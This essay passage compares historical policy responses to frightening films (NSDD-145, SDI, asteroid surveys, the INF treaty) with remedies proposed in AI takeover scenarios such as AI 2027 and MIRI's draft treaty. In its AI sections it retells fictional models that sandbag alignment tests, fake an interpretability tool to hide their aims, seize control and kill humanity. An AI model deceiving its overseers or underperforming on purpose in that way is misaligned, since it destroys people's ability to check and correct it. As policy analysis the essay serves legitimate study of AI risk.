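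On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (NSDD-145). It created a steering group of cabinet members under the national security adviser, with a committee below it to write detailed policies. It made the secretary of defense responsible for carrying them out and the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the work. The director could examine government systems for weak points, approve all security standards and equipment, and run a centre to certify that systems were secure. Because Reagan was mostly instructing his own departments, his signature was enough to start the work.

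Kaplan says that Reagan's question prompted the memos and studies that led to this directive. The CIA's copy of an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), slightly complicates this account. In a cover note of 7 September 1983, a CIA official explains that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The official adds that including computers significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial, but doesn't mention the film.

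These dates fit Kaplan's account. The group met less than three months after Reagan asked his question, and the big addition to the old policy was the subject he had asked about. The dates also fit the explanation that the NSA wanted the job and saw its chance, and both accounts could be true. An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency "engineered" the directive through the Reagan administration in 1984, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the memo.

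The remedy had little to do with the film's own moral. Lasker says the message was to keep humans in the loop on nuclear weapons, and that General James Hartinger, the NORAD commander he met while researching the script, loved it. NSDD-145 deals with the open port that the writers needed to get their hero into the computer, not with who decides to launch missiles. Members of Congress took up the hacking too. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that they screened clips from the film at committee hearings on the subject. In October 1984, Congress passed the first federal computer crime law.

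### Congress changes the office

The directive's text is milder than Kaplan's account, which says it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including business and personal ones. Officials were to encourage, advise and "where appropriate" assist private companies, and they needed permission from the head of a department to examine its facilities. But the directive also covered sensitive unclassified government information, and it didn't define "sensitive".

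*Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill that settled the matter, sets out the objections. Of the 22 voting members on the new policy committee, 12 came from defence and intelligence agencies. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, testified that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, noted that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by labelling what would ordinarily be a regulation a national security directive. Witnesses from the General Accounting Office warned that existing laws had already given much of the job to civilian offices.

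In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, signed the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. Critics feared that the government would extend the policy to contractors. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it the following March after negotiating with the House committees. Later in 1987 Congress passed the Computer Security Act. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computers and limited the NSA to giving technical advice. EPIC says the NSA kept trying to get the role back, notably through a 1989 agreement with the civilian agency.

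The remedy therefore lasted longer than the president's choice of office to carry it out. A president can quickly assign a task to an office, but if Congress distrusts that office, it can give the task to another.

It probably did not make computers much safer, at least in the first years. In 1985 the General Accounting Office surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable. Some agencies did not change their passwords periodically. In 1987 the office reported that none of nine agencies building new systems for sensitive work had treated security as a system requirement.

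### Missile defence before the film and after it

Reagan proposed his best-known remedy for nuclear war before he saw either film. On 23 March 1983 he called on scientists to build weapons that could stop Soviet missiles in flight. His government named the programme the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents called "Star Wars".

Science-fiction writers had some connection with it. After Reagan's election in November 1980, the novelist Jerry Pournelle formed the Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy, which had about 50 members, according to The Space Review. The list in the council's 1981 report includes the novelists Robert Heinlein, Larry Niven and Poul Anderson, as well as an astronaut, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Pournelle promised that statesmen who led mankind permanently into space "will be remembered when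 Isabella the Great and Columbus are long forgotten".

Bankston says that Niven and Pournelle directly inspired Reagan's idea. Time's account gives officials the main role. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, wanted an ally for missile defence and found one in Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy. Late in 1982 they produced a briefing paper that put McFarlane's views under Watkins's name. On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs had lunch with Reagan, nominally to discuss offensive weapons. Watkins urged a major research effort on defence, and McFarlane asked, as if it had just occurred to him, whether this could lead to deployable systems. Watkins said it could. Reagan gave his speech less than six weeks later. Pournelle's council met that August to draft a reaction to it, which suggests that the writers were following the policy at least as much as leading it. Any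 influence they had came through advice and lobbying, not through a frightening story.

The remedy was easy to name, and the government had offices that could carry it out. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) formally began in January 1984 and inherited about $1 billion in existing projects, according to Physics Today. For the 1987 budget year, Reagan asked for $5.35 billion and Congress voted $3.5 billion.

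The weak point of SDI was that its missile shield might not work. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted the physicist Richard Garwin as saying there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that the shield could be effective. Henry Kendall, another physicist, argued that a determined enemy with nuclear missiles could get through any shield. SDI therefore gave officials something to fund, as a grant for alignment research does, but not a remedy known to work.

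Later presidents wanted a smaller defence that could stop a few missiles. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty with Moscow that restricted such defences. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* that this made a nationwide system possible. The Pentagon then built interceptors in Alaska and California, at a cost of more than $50 billion.

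In Kathryn Bigelow's thriller *A House of Dynamite* (2025), US interceptors fail to stop a nuclear missile heading for Chicago. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the interceptor system, called the scenario inaccurate in an internal memo of 16 October 2025 (Bloomberg, in The Japan Times, 2025). Staff wrote the memo so that the subject would not take the agency's leaders by surprise. The film gives the interceptors about an even chance of success. According to NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' over defense missile portrayal*, the agency answered that this figure came from earlier prototypes and that current interceptors had a 100% record in tests for more than a decade.

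Critics sided with the filmmakers. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote, in a letter his office published, that the film was consistent with the public record on the system's past performance. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, Grego (2025) says the movie is right, though the full answer is more nuanced. Laura Grego is a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has opposed missile defence since the 1980s, so her view is no surprise. The agency also has an interest in defending its own programme. A perfect test score means little unless the tests were numerous and resembled a real attack, in which the defenders don't choose the day and the enemy may send decoys.

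The Pentagon office in charge of the interceptors still treated a film in which they miss as a reason to have more of them. Slayton reports that the memo argued the film "highlights that deterrence can fail" and so reinforces the need for missile defence. Supporters of disarmament could draw the opposite lesson from the same scene.

By then President Trump had already chosen the remedy, a national missile shield that he ordered in January 2025 and later named Golden Dome. Bigelow had shot her film at the end of 2024, so neither can have prompted the other. In April 2026 the Missile Defense Agency's director told a House subcommittee that the agency's systems had saved thousands of lives in combat over the past year (Collins, 2026). That is good evidence that the United States can shoot down some kinds of missile, but weaker evidence about the case in the film, because no one has ever fired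 an intercontinental missile at an American city.

A country can build a missile shield without a rival's agreement, but the rival can respond by building more missiles. This could defeat the purpose of a shield against an arsenal the size of Russia's, although it hardly matters against a single missile, as in the film. Kendall made this objection forty years earlier.

### Spaceguard

Arthur C. Clarke included a remedy in his novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), in which governments set up Spaceguard to watch for asteroids after one devastates northern Italy in 2077. NASA's planners used the name in a 1992 report on the search for asteroids, and people have since used it loosely for all such work, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short history of the agency's programme.

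The novel supplied a name, but a real collision seems to have done more to get the programme started. The comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994, and the NASA history describes this as a significant push for the programme. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across, which are large enough to do damage all over the world.

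Two films about such impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out in the same year. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, told MEL Magazine that the advisers on both wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously, and he credits the films with helping to bring about public hearings. The dates are too close together to show whether the films affected the target. Kirby uses the term "WarGames Effect" for scientists' use of film to present a frightening future and tell the audience it can prevent it. This is nearly the combination of threat and efficacy that Witte recommended.

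The 1998 target did well on the five questions. The act came with a number and a deadline, NASA had the job, astronomers knew how to find asteroids with telescopes, and no other country had to take part. No other country had an active government survey, according to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*. By March 2013 NASA had found 95% of the roughly 1,000 largest objects. The last question is complicated by the target being 90% of an estimated total. NASA can count the asteroids it has found, but officials can judge completion only as well as astronomers can estimate how many are still missing.

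In 2005 Congress again ordered a search, with a harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, within fifteen years. The task, the agency and the way of counting were the same, but this time the money and the telescopes fell short. The National Research Council found that the $4 million the country spent on the search each year was too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects*. By 2013, about 10% of an estimated 13,000 to 20,000 such objects had been found, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013). NASA's administrator told the House that at current budgets the agency would miss the 2020 deadline by ten years.

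At a House hearing nearly twenty years after the 2005 order, chairman Brian Babin said the figure had reached only 44%, according to the Space Foundation. The senior Democrat complained about a proposed 47% cut to the part of NASA that pays for the search. Mainzer (2025) explained in *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* that nobody had yet deployed a telescope sensitive enough to spot enough asteroids while they are far away and faint. A space telescope built to do this was then about two and a half years from launch.

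Stopping an asteroid takes more than finding it. The B612 Foundation, which campaigns on the danger from asteroids, said in a statement carried by SpaceRef that the world needs early warning, a proven way to deflect an asteroid, and a standing process for deciding when to do it. NASA partly met the second need in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its path, Payload reports. The decision process may be the hardest of the three, because a deflection could move the expected point of impact from one country towards another, and a single agency could not easily settle a question that concerns both.

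### *The Day After* and the missile treaty

*The Day After* shows the destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, according to the notes to Reagan's diary for that day. The president had seen a tape at Camp David six weeks earlier. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed".

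The film shows people what a nuclear war would do to them. No character finds a way to prevent it, and the film proposes no measure that the president could sign.

Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark change in Reagan's language and policy towards Moscow, which historians call the "Reagan reversal". Gizmodo, by contrast, argues from the two diary entries that mention the film that Reagan thought it validated his existing tough policy. Weinberg, who sat through the Camp David screenings, denies that films influenced Reagan's Soviet policy. He says Reagan watched them for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons well before. Weinberg is a loyal former aide and would hardly want people to think that television made foreign policy, but he also says that *WarGames* weighed on Reagan's mind a little.

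Reagan had other reasons to fear nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes an accelerated course in command and control in November 1981, when he flew on the plane from which a president would direct such a war and was briefed on the military's command system. After the war scare of 1983, intelligence officials gave him evidence that the Soviet leaders might have feared an American attack. He concluded that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with them face to face, according to documents the National Security Archive published in 2013. A film could have deepened a fear like this, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of the briefings.

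Reagan had proposed the remedy in November 1981, two years before the film. Both countries would give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which can reach targets a few thousand kilometres away. The Soviet government refused. On 23 November 1983, three days after the broadcast, its negotiators walked out of the talks as new American missiles arrived in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987.

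Historians offer several explanations for the change. Wittner notes that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders have denied the popular one, that Reagan's arms build-up forced Moscow to give way. He gives much of the credit to the movement against nuclear weapons. If he is right, the film could also have helped by strengthening public feeling. But most of the change between the walkout and the signing happened in Moscow, where the film can't have had much influence. The record supports, at most, the claim that the film may have made Reagan a little readier to deal with Gorbachev when the chance came.

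In October 1983 the treaty failed the fourth question for a usable remedy, because it depended on a government that was refusing to agree. By 1987 that government was willing, and the treaty also did well on the other questions. The president's office could negotiate it, though the Senate had to approve it. The missiles were large objects at known sites, and inspectors could watch crews destroy them. The National Security Archive (2019) says the treaty broke new ground in verification, and that most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections and deeper cuts came from the Soviet side. Anyone who proposes a US-China agreement on AI has to ask whether it would have a willing partner and something inspectors could count, as Reagan's treaty did.

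A remedy that depends on consent can end when one party withdraws. In October 2018 the United States, which had accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, announced that it would leave, and the treaty expired on 2 August 2019. It still eliminated a whole class of weapons for three decades, which is more than most remedies that don't require consent have achieved.

### The four remedies against the five questions

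| Remedy | Is the act named? | Which office has the power and the money? | Does the technique exist? | Does it work without rivals' consent? | Can officials tell it is done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security directive, 1984 | Yes, set standards and inspect government systems | The president, through the NSA, until Congress changed the office for civilian systems | Largely | Yes | In part, by checking plans and standards |
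| Missile shield, 1983 and 2025 | Yes, pay for research and interceptors | The Pentagon, once Congress has voted the money | Unproven against a large attack | Yes against a few missiles, doubtful against many | Yes for building it, no for whether it would work |
| Asteroid survey, 1998 | Yes, find 90% of the largest objects in ten years | NASA, on orders from Congress | Yes for the largest objects, not yet for smaller ones | Yes | Yes, against an estimated total |
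| INF treaty, 1987 | Yes, destroy a class of missiles | The president, with the Senate's approval | Yes | No, but consent was available by 1987 | Yes, by counting |

In all four cases, specialists or officials had a proposal before the alarm or independently of it. The NSA had a draft and wanted to run computer security, and astronomers had telescopes and a survey plan. Watkins and McFarlane already wanted missile defence, and Reagan's negotiators had been offering a treaty since 1981. Only Clarke had written the remedy into the plot, and the order from Congress came about twenty-five years after his novel. Whether a story contains a fix seems to matter less than whether some office already has one and wants to use it.

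A ready proposal also wasn't enough when it needed someone else's agreement. Reagan's missile offer had someone responsible for it, the president's support and a hugely popular film on the subject, but it made no progress until the government in Moscow changed. He took up two remedies he could start alone, the directive and the research on a shield, and both were under way within fifteen months.

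The money a remedy received had little to do with how well it worked. Congress voted $3.5 billion in a single year for a missile shield that leading physicists said could not work. Two decades later, the country was spending $4 million a year to look for asteroids, which astronomers had a proven way to do. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a large impact is a much rarer danger than a missile attack and involves no enemy.

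## What do AI takeover stories ask officials to do?

### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as each uses its AI models to speed up research into better ones. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

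By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 doing AI research at about fifty times human speed. Training has taught Agent-4 only to look honest, and it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

OpenBrain finds evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added, which suggests that it has been underperforming on purpose. Probes that work a little like brain scans detect thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. The safety team asks management to shelve Agent-4 until they know what is going on, but management hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times.

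Congress sends out subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House expands its existing contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company executives. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. The story splits into two endings depending on how the committee votes.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust, then the government's. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a sham peace, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

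In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They question isolated copies, whose contradictory lies are enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its plans, and develops stronger models from there. Humans stay in control, though a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

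The remedy in the plot is a slowdown at one company that lasts long enough for alignment researchers to do their work. A ten-member committee can order it, and some of the members run that company. The committee doesn't exist until October 2027, so someone at the Commerce Department who read the scenario in 2025 could not vote on a slowdown.

Officials in the story use some powers that real officials would recognise, including the contract. In the slowdown ending, the president also uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close the most advanced projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American rivals. He sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. This works only because the heads of those companies agree to it in return for places in the merged project. In both endings,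 officials and OpenBrain have already agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anything looks suspicious. But these powers are part of the plot, and the authors don't advise anyone to use them.

On the AI 2027 website, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In an appendix they add that the slowdown ending isn't a road map either. They wrote it by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down was better than racing, but they reject many of the choices in that ending. They promised policy recommendations in later work.

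This is a reasonable position for forecasters. If they expect officials to fumble, an honest forecast has to show that, and adding a remedy to please readers would make it worse. But many readers of a story about the end of humanity presumably want to know what to do, and a disclaimer doesn't help them.

### What the authors told people in government

Some readers objected that the scenario offered no path forward. They argued that it makes officials choose between racing and pausing while China is two months behind, and that officials who see the choice that way will always race. Others thought the slowdown ending needed too much luck. It depends on a well-timed leak, rival executives who give up their companies, and an Agent-4 clumsy enough to get caught. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly concede the last point, writing that scheming like Agent-4's could very plausibly go unnoticed.

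Campaigners could add their own remedy to a scenario. On the day *AI 2027* appeared, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, praised it as something that everyone from policymakers to the general public should absorb. The group's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) then turns to its existing recommendations to the Trump administration, the main one being national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. Nobody in *AI 2027* proposes such audits. The group attached its own proposal to a new alarm, as the biodefence experts did with *The Cobra Event*. It was not a disinterested reviewer, since its founder, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote the scenario.

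AI Futures Project gave its advice separately, in the blog post *What you can do about AI 2027*, which describes a world that would be ready for very fast AI progress. In that world, government agencies regularly interview the top researchers at AI companies, and the companies report how much AI is speeding up their research. The companies also publish safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system won't cause a catastrophe, and hold back systems whose safety cases are too weak. The United States and China coordinate, slow down if they have to, and enforce the deal with inspectors and devices on the chips.

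The post has a heading for readers in government and AI companies, but only two sentences under it. The first promises detailed recommendations with the group's next project, and the second encourages these readers to steer towards the world just described in the meantime. Readers who want to change careers get far more, including the names of fellowships, job boards and places to donate. Officials would have to wait for the next project to get advice that specific.

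A later guest post on the same blog, Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, was more specific. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Marsh had worked closely with the group and wrote that most of its staff tentatively agreed with him. He wants Congress to create a small joint committee for two years, with its own staff and the power to subpoena the heads of AI companies. He wants the executive branch to build a registry of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them, and to prepare a plan for converting data centres so that they can run approved models but can't train new ones.

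These are much closer to usable remedies than anything in the scenario. The first needs a vote of both houses, but Marsh thinks the executive branch could start on the other two immediately. Nobody has built the equipment for the data centres, and Marsh asks for public money to develop it.

He also explains why scenario writers are slow to recommend policies. Some proposals look great, he says, until someone traces their effects step by step through a scenario, and then it becomes hard to tell whether they help. His example is export controls, on which opinions within the group differ. A larger American lead might give the United States time to spend on safety, or it might make Washington less interested in a deal with Beijing. This is a good reason for caution, because a story that leads an official to act on the wrong remedy could do more harm than one that offers none.

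### A book that came with a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. They argue that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely kill everyone, whoever built it, and part of the book is a fictional story in which this happens.

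Yudkowsky and Soares state a remedy, which *AI 2027* does not. They say nobody should build superintelligent AI. Soares discussed how to achieve this with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. According to the summary of their discussion, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligent AI.

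Members of the House and the Senate then asked what specific legislation would help. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its authors are not policy experts and that the answer depends on what the questioner wants. Some bills would be easier to pass today but would do less good directly, serving mostly as stepping stones. Others would address the core of the problem but seem harder to pass. MIRI had much more to say about the second group, so it offered a draft treaty.

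Lawmakers asked MIRI what to do. A member of the House has no formal role in making a treaty, and a senator can only speak in favour of one and vote for it if it reaches the Senate. These lawmakers could have introduced the stepping-stone bills themselves, but MIRI said the least about that part of its answer. In its defence, MIRI thinks the small measures wouldn't save anyone, and it would be odd to recommend them just because they are easy.

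In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is more than fifty pages long with its appendices. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and check on one another. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

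In a conference version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. They caution that the political will doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. If companies learn to train a dangerous model with fewer chips, for example, a limit on the scale of training will catch fewer such models. The claim of technical sufficiency is the team's judgement of its own design, and nobody has tried any part of the agreement between states that distrust each other.

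The draft still has some value because an official who wanted an AI treaty would now have a text to start from, which was not true when *AI 2027* came out. Reagan's missile offer had similar value in the years when Moscow refused it.

### Older stories with other remedies

Takeover stories haven't always suggested a pause or a treaty. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the US president gives a computer sole control of the country's nuclear missiles. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to launch if anyone interferes. Scientists secretly try to disarm the missiles, but they fail because the computer detects the attempt.

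The obvious lesson is not to give a computer control of the missiles, which is roughly the intended moral of *WarGames*. This remedy does very well on the five questions. A president can order it alone, it requires no new technique, it works whatever Moscow does, and an inspector can check that a launch still requires a human. It would do much less about Agent-4, which starts with no weapons and gains power by being useful. In the race ending, the generals eventually take people out of the loop, but by then Agent-5 is already advising most of the government.

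In more recent stories, the danger comes from how the AI is trained, and the remedy lies in training too. In her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which the AI Futures Project recommends, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a model by rewarding it whenever human judges like its work. She argues that the model would learn to win high ratings by any means, including deception, and would eventually have reason to take control. The countermeasures in her title are mostly ways of training and testing models. Engineers would have to invent them and a company would have to use them, so a government official could at best sponsor the work.

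### A pause, a treaty and alignment research

The table below applies the five questions to the three usual remedies. "Pause" here means one that a single government imposes on its own companies.

| Remedy | Is the act named? | Which office has the power and the money? | Does the technique exist? | Does it work without rivals' consent? | Can officials tell it is done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by one country | Only if the order says what must stop and when it may restart | Unclear; in *AI 2027*, a committee that doesn't yet exist | Yes | An order needs no consent, but rivals can defeat its purpose | In part; data centres are easy to find, but what they compute is not |
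| Treaty | Yes, now that drafts exist | The president and the Senate, with foreign governments | In part | No | Only as far as verification allows |
| Alignment research | Yes, as a grant | Agencies that fund research | For research, yes; for a dependable method, no | Yes | Yes for the spending, no for the result |

Whoever pauses alone loses ground. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October 2027 building a less capable model than it had in September, and it loses its two-month lead. It catches up again because the president has given it five times DeepCent's computing power. A country without such an advantage would fall behind, and its officials would know this when deciding whether to pause.

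A strong reply is that shelving a model that can't be trusted gives up very little. If Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain, the committee doesn't sacrifice a lead by switching it off, because the lead belongs to Agent-4. The race is then worth nothing to either country, and stopping is in a country's own interest whatever its rival does. But the committee has to vote while the evidence is inconclusive, so its members weigh a certain loss against a danger they can't confirm. Stopping one dangerous model also doesn't protect anyone from a rival's. In the story, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too and continues anyway. A short pause by a company with a comfortable lead seems defensible, but a long pause by a single country would probably fail the fourth question.

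Marsh describes a middle course, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then uses that time for alignment research. He thinks an agreement would be much safer, partly because China might escalate towards war if the United States tried to build such a lead.

A treaty needs the rival's consent, which depends on verification. The officials in *AI 2027* see some hope for this, since large data centres are hard to miss and past nuclear treaties offer a starting point. By December 2027, in the slowdown ending, both governments have worked on the technology for enforcing a deal. The diplomats consider a joint project, an international regulator and a complete halt. But neither side wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the technology to guarantee the other's honesty, so they do nothing. In the race ending, the Chinese leader offers huge concessions for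 a pause, and the American president refuses because his side is winning, so an official's own government can also be the one that withholds consent.

But governments already employ diplomats to negotiate treaties, and any administration can open talks without asking Congress. The first agreement could also be modest. Marsh suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other about their AI progress and verifying each other's large data centres, without limiting anything yet. He argues for doing this soon, because China is learning to make its own chips and there are more chips to find every year.

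I find this reply convincing but limited. An official can order preparations for a treaty and should be able to tell when inspectors have a working method. But officials could prepare for years without getting a usable treaty.

Alignment research does best on the fourth question, because a government can pay for it without anyone's agreement. It does worst on the last. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the field has no settled set of best practices, and that for years it has been easy to find at least one expert who will call almost any approach safe. In their slowdown ending, the Chinese leadership is unwilling to fall behind and orders DeepCent to adopt a strategy that seems workable to everyone in the room. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that the model means no harm, so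 an official who asked for proof that alignment had worked would have been given convincing but false evidence.

Governments routinely fund research that has no defined endpoint. Nobody expects a health agency to say in which year it will finish cancer research, and officials track the money, the researchers and the results along the way. They could partly do the same for AI alignment. OpenBrain has only about ten alignment researchers in its secret project before the crisis, so an official who funded another fifty would have made a measurable difference to staffing. But success is harder to confirm in alignment than in cancer research. A trial shows whether a cancer drug works, while an AI system might be trying to look safe when it isn't. A good test result is then weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as the system gets cleverer.

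Safety cases might help a little by giving officials a document to demand. An official can confirm that a company has filed one, but judging whether its argument is sound takes expertise on questions that nobody has settled yet.

Of the three remedies, I expect a frightened minister to choose research, because a grant is easy to approve and few people would object to it. Research would also most easily let a minister feel that the problem is under control.

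### What Vice President Vance said

One senior reader, Vice President JD Vance, has talked about his reaction in public. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). His next guest was Vance, whom he interviewed in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat described Vance as the administration's point person on AI and mentioned that the previous guest had been prophesying doom.

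Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He expected AI to make truck drivers safer and better paid, just as cash machines had changed bank tellers' work without replacing the tellers. He worried more about teenagers preferring chatbots to other people and about bank accounts no longer being secure. Then he volunteered that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the episode. He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

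Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't mean the ultimate Skynet scenario, named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Vance said he didn't know, and that part of the problem was the arms race. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might be enslaved to AI that China controlled. He added that the American government isn't equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Catholic Church is, and that he hoped Pope Leo would take on the role.

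One reading is that the scenario failed to move him. He had read an account of how racing China could end in human extinction, yet he gave the same reason for not pausing that OpenBrain's managers give for keeping Agent-4 running. None of the worries he listed was about an AI system with its own aims, and when the conversation turned to what the government might do, he talked about the Pope.

The other reading is that the scenario had made Vance willing to discuss a pause. Washington had treated technology as a contest with China for over a decade, and a vice president could easily have called the idea absurd. Instead, he said he didn't know and raised a practical objection. He didn't deny that AI could get out of control or say a pause would be wrong if China paused too. An agreement that each side could verify would address most of what he said.

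The interview doesn't show which reading is right. Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause, and a careful politician also says "I don't know" to avoid answering. Nobody had asked Vance the same question before he read the scenario, so there is no earlier answer to compare. The fear of losing to China can't be attributed to *AI 2027* either, because he would certainly have encountered it elsewhere.

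Vance's objection is the fourth question, about rivals' consent, and *AI 2027* gave him no answer to it, since its diplomats fail to reach a deal in time. He would also have been stuck on the second question, because a vice president runs no department and can sign very little on his own authority. Even if the scenario had fully persuaded him, he would have had to persuade someone else. Clinton was better placed on both counts when he finished *The Cobra Event*, because he was president and the experts he called in wanted something he could ask Congress to buy.

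The AI Futures Project later addressed the question Vance had raised. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

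## Does a takeover scenario written as a plan do better?

In July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the recommendations it had promised. The group announced it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, under the heading "The least bad plan we currently know of". Like *AI 2027*, it is a dated story, with more than a dozen supplements on how the parts of the plan would work. In the group's default forecast, companies build superintelligence in 2030, but in the story the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040.

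Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains the rules the authors followed. American leaders make only good choices, while every other government behaves as the authors expect it would, and cheats when that benefits it. Alexander is well informed about the plan but not neutral. Some of his writing went into it, though less than into *AI 2027*, and he and the team left his name off partly so that he could discuss it more freely. He has also recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment the deal depends on.

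Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what happens next. This is close to Kingdon's view. The AI Futures Project wants to have a deal ready for the day an AI system frightens a president, as the biodefence experts had a purchase ready for Clinton.

### The deal, step by step

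In the story, AI systems alarm Washington several times in the late 2020s. Alexander calls these "Mythos moments", after an Anthropic model that drew a response from the White House in 2026. According to the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose a strategy in 2029. Analysts warn against the US slowing down alone, so the president proposes a joint deal, and Beijing accepts.

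The deal is meant to hold even if each side expects the other to cheat. It starts with chips that nobody has made yet. Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do. Alexander thinks this would be easy, because it mostly tightens controls that already exist.

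Next, the governments look for the chips that companies have already sold. Most of them are in data centres that use the output of whole power plants, so they are hard to hide. Investigators trace the rest through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. By the scenario's estimate, this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

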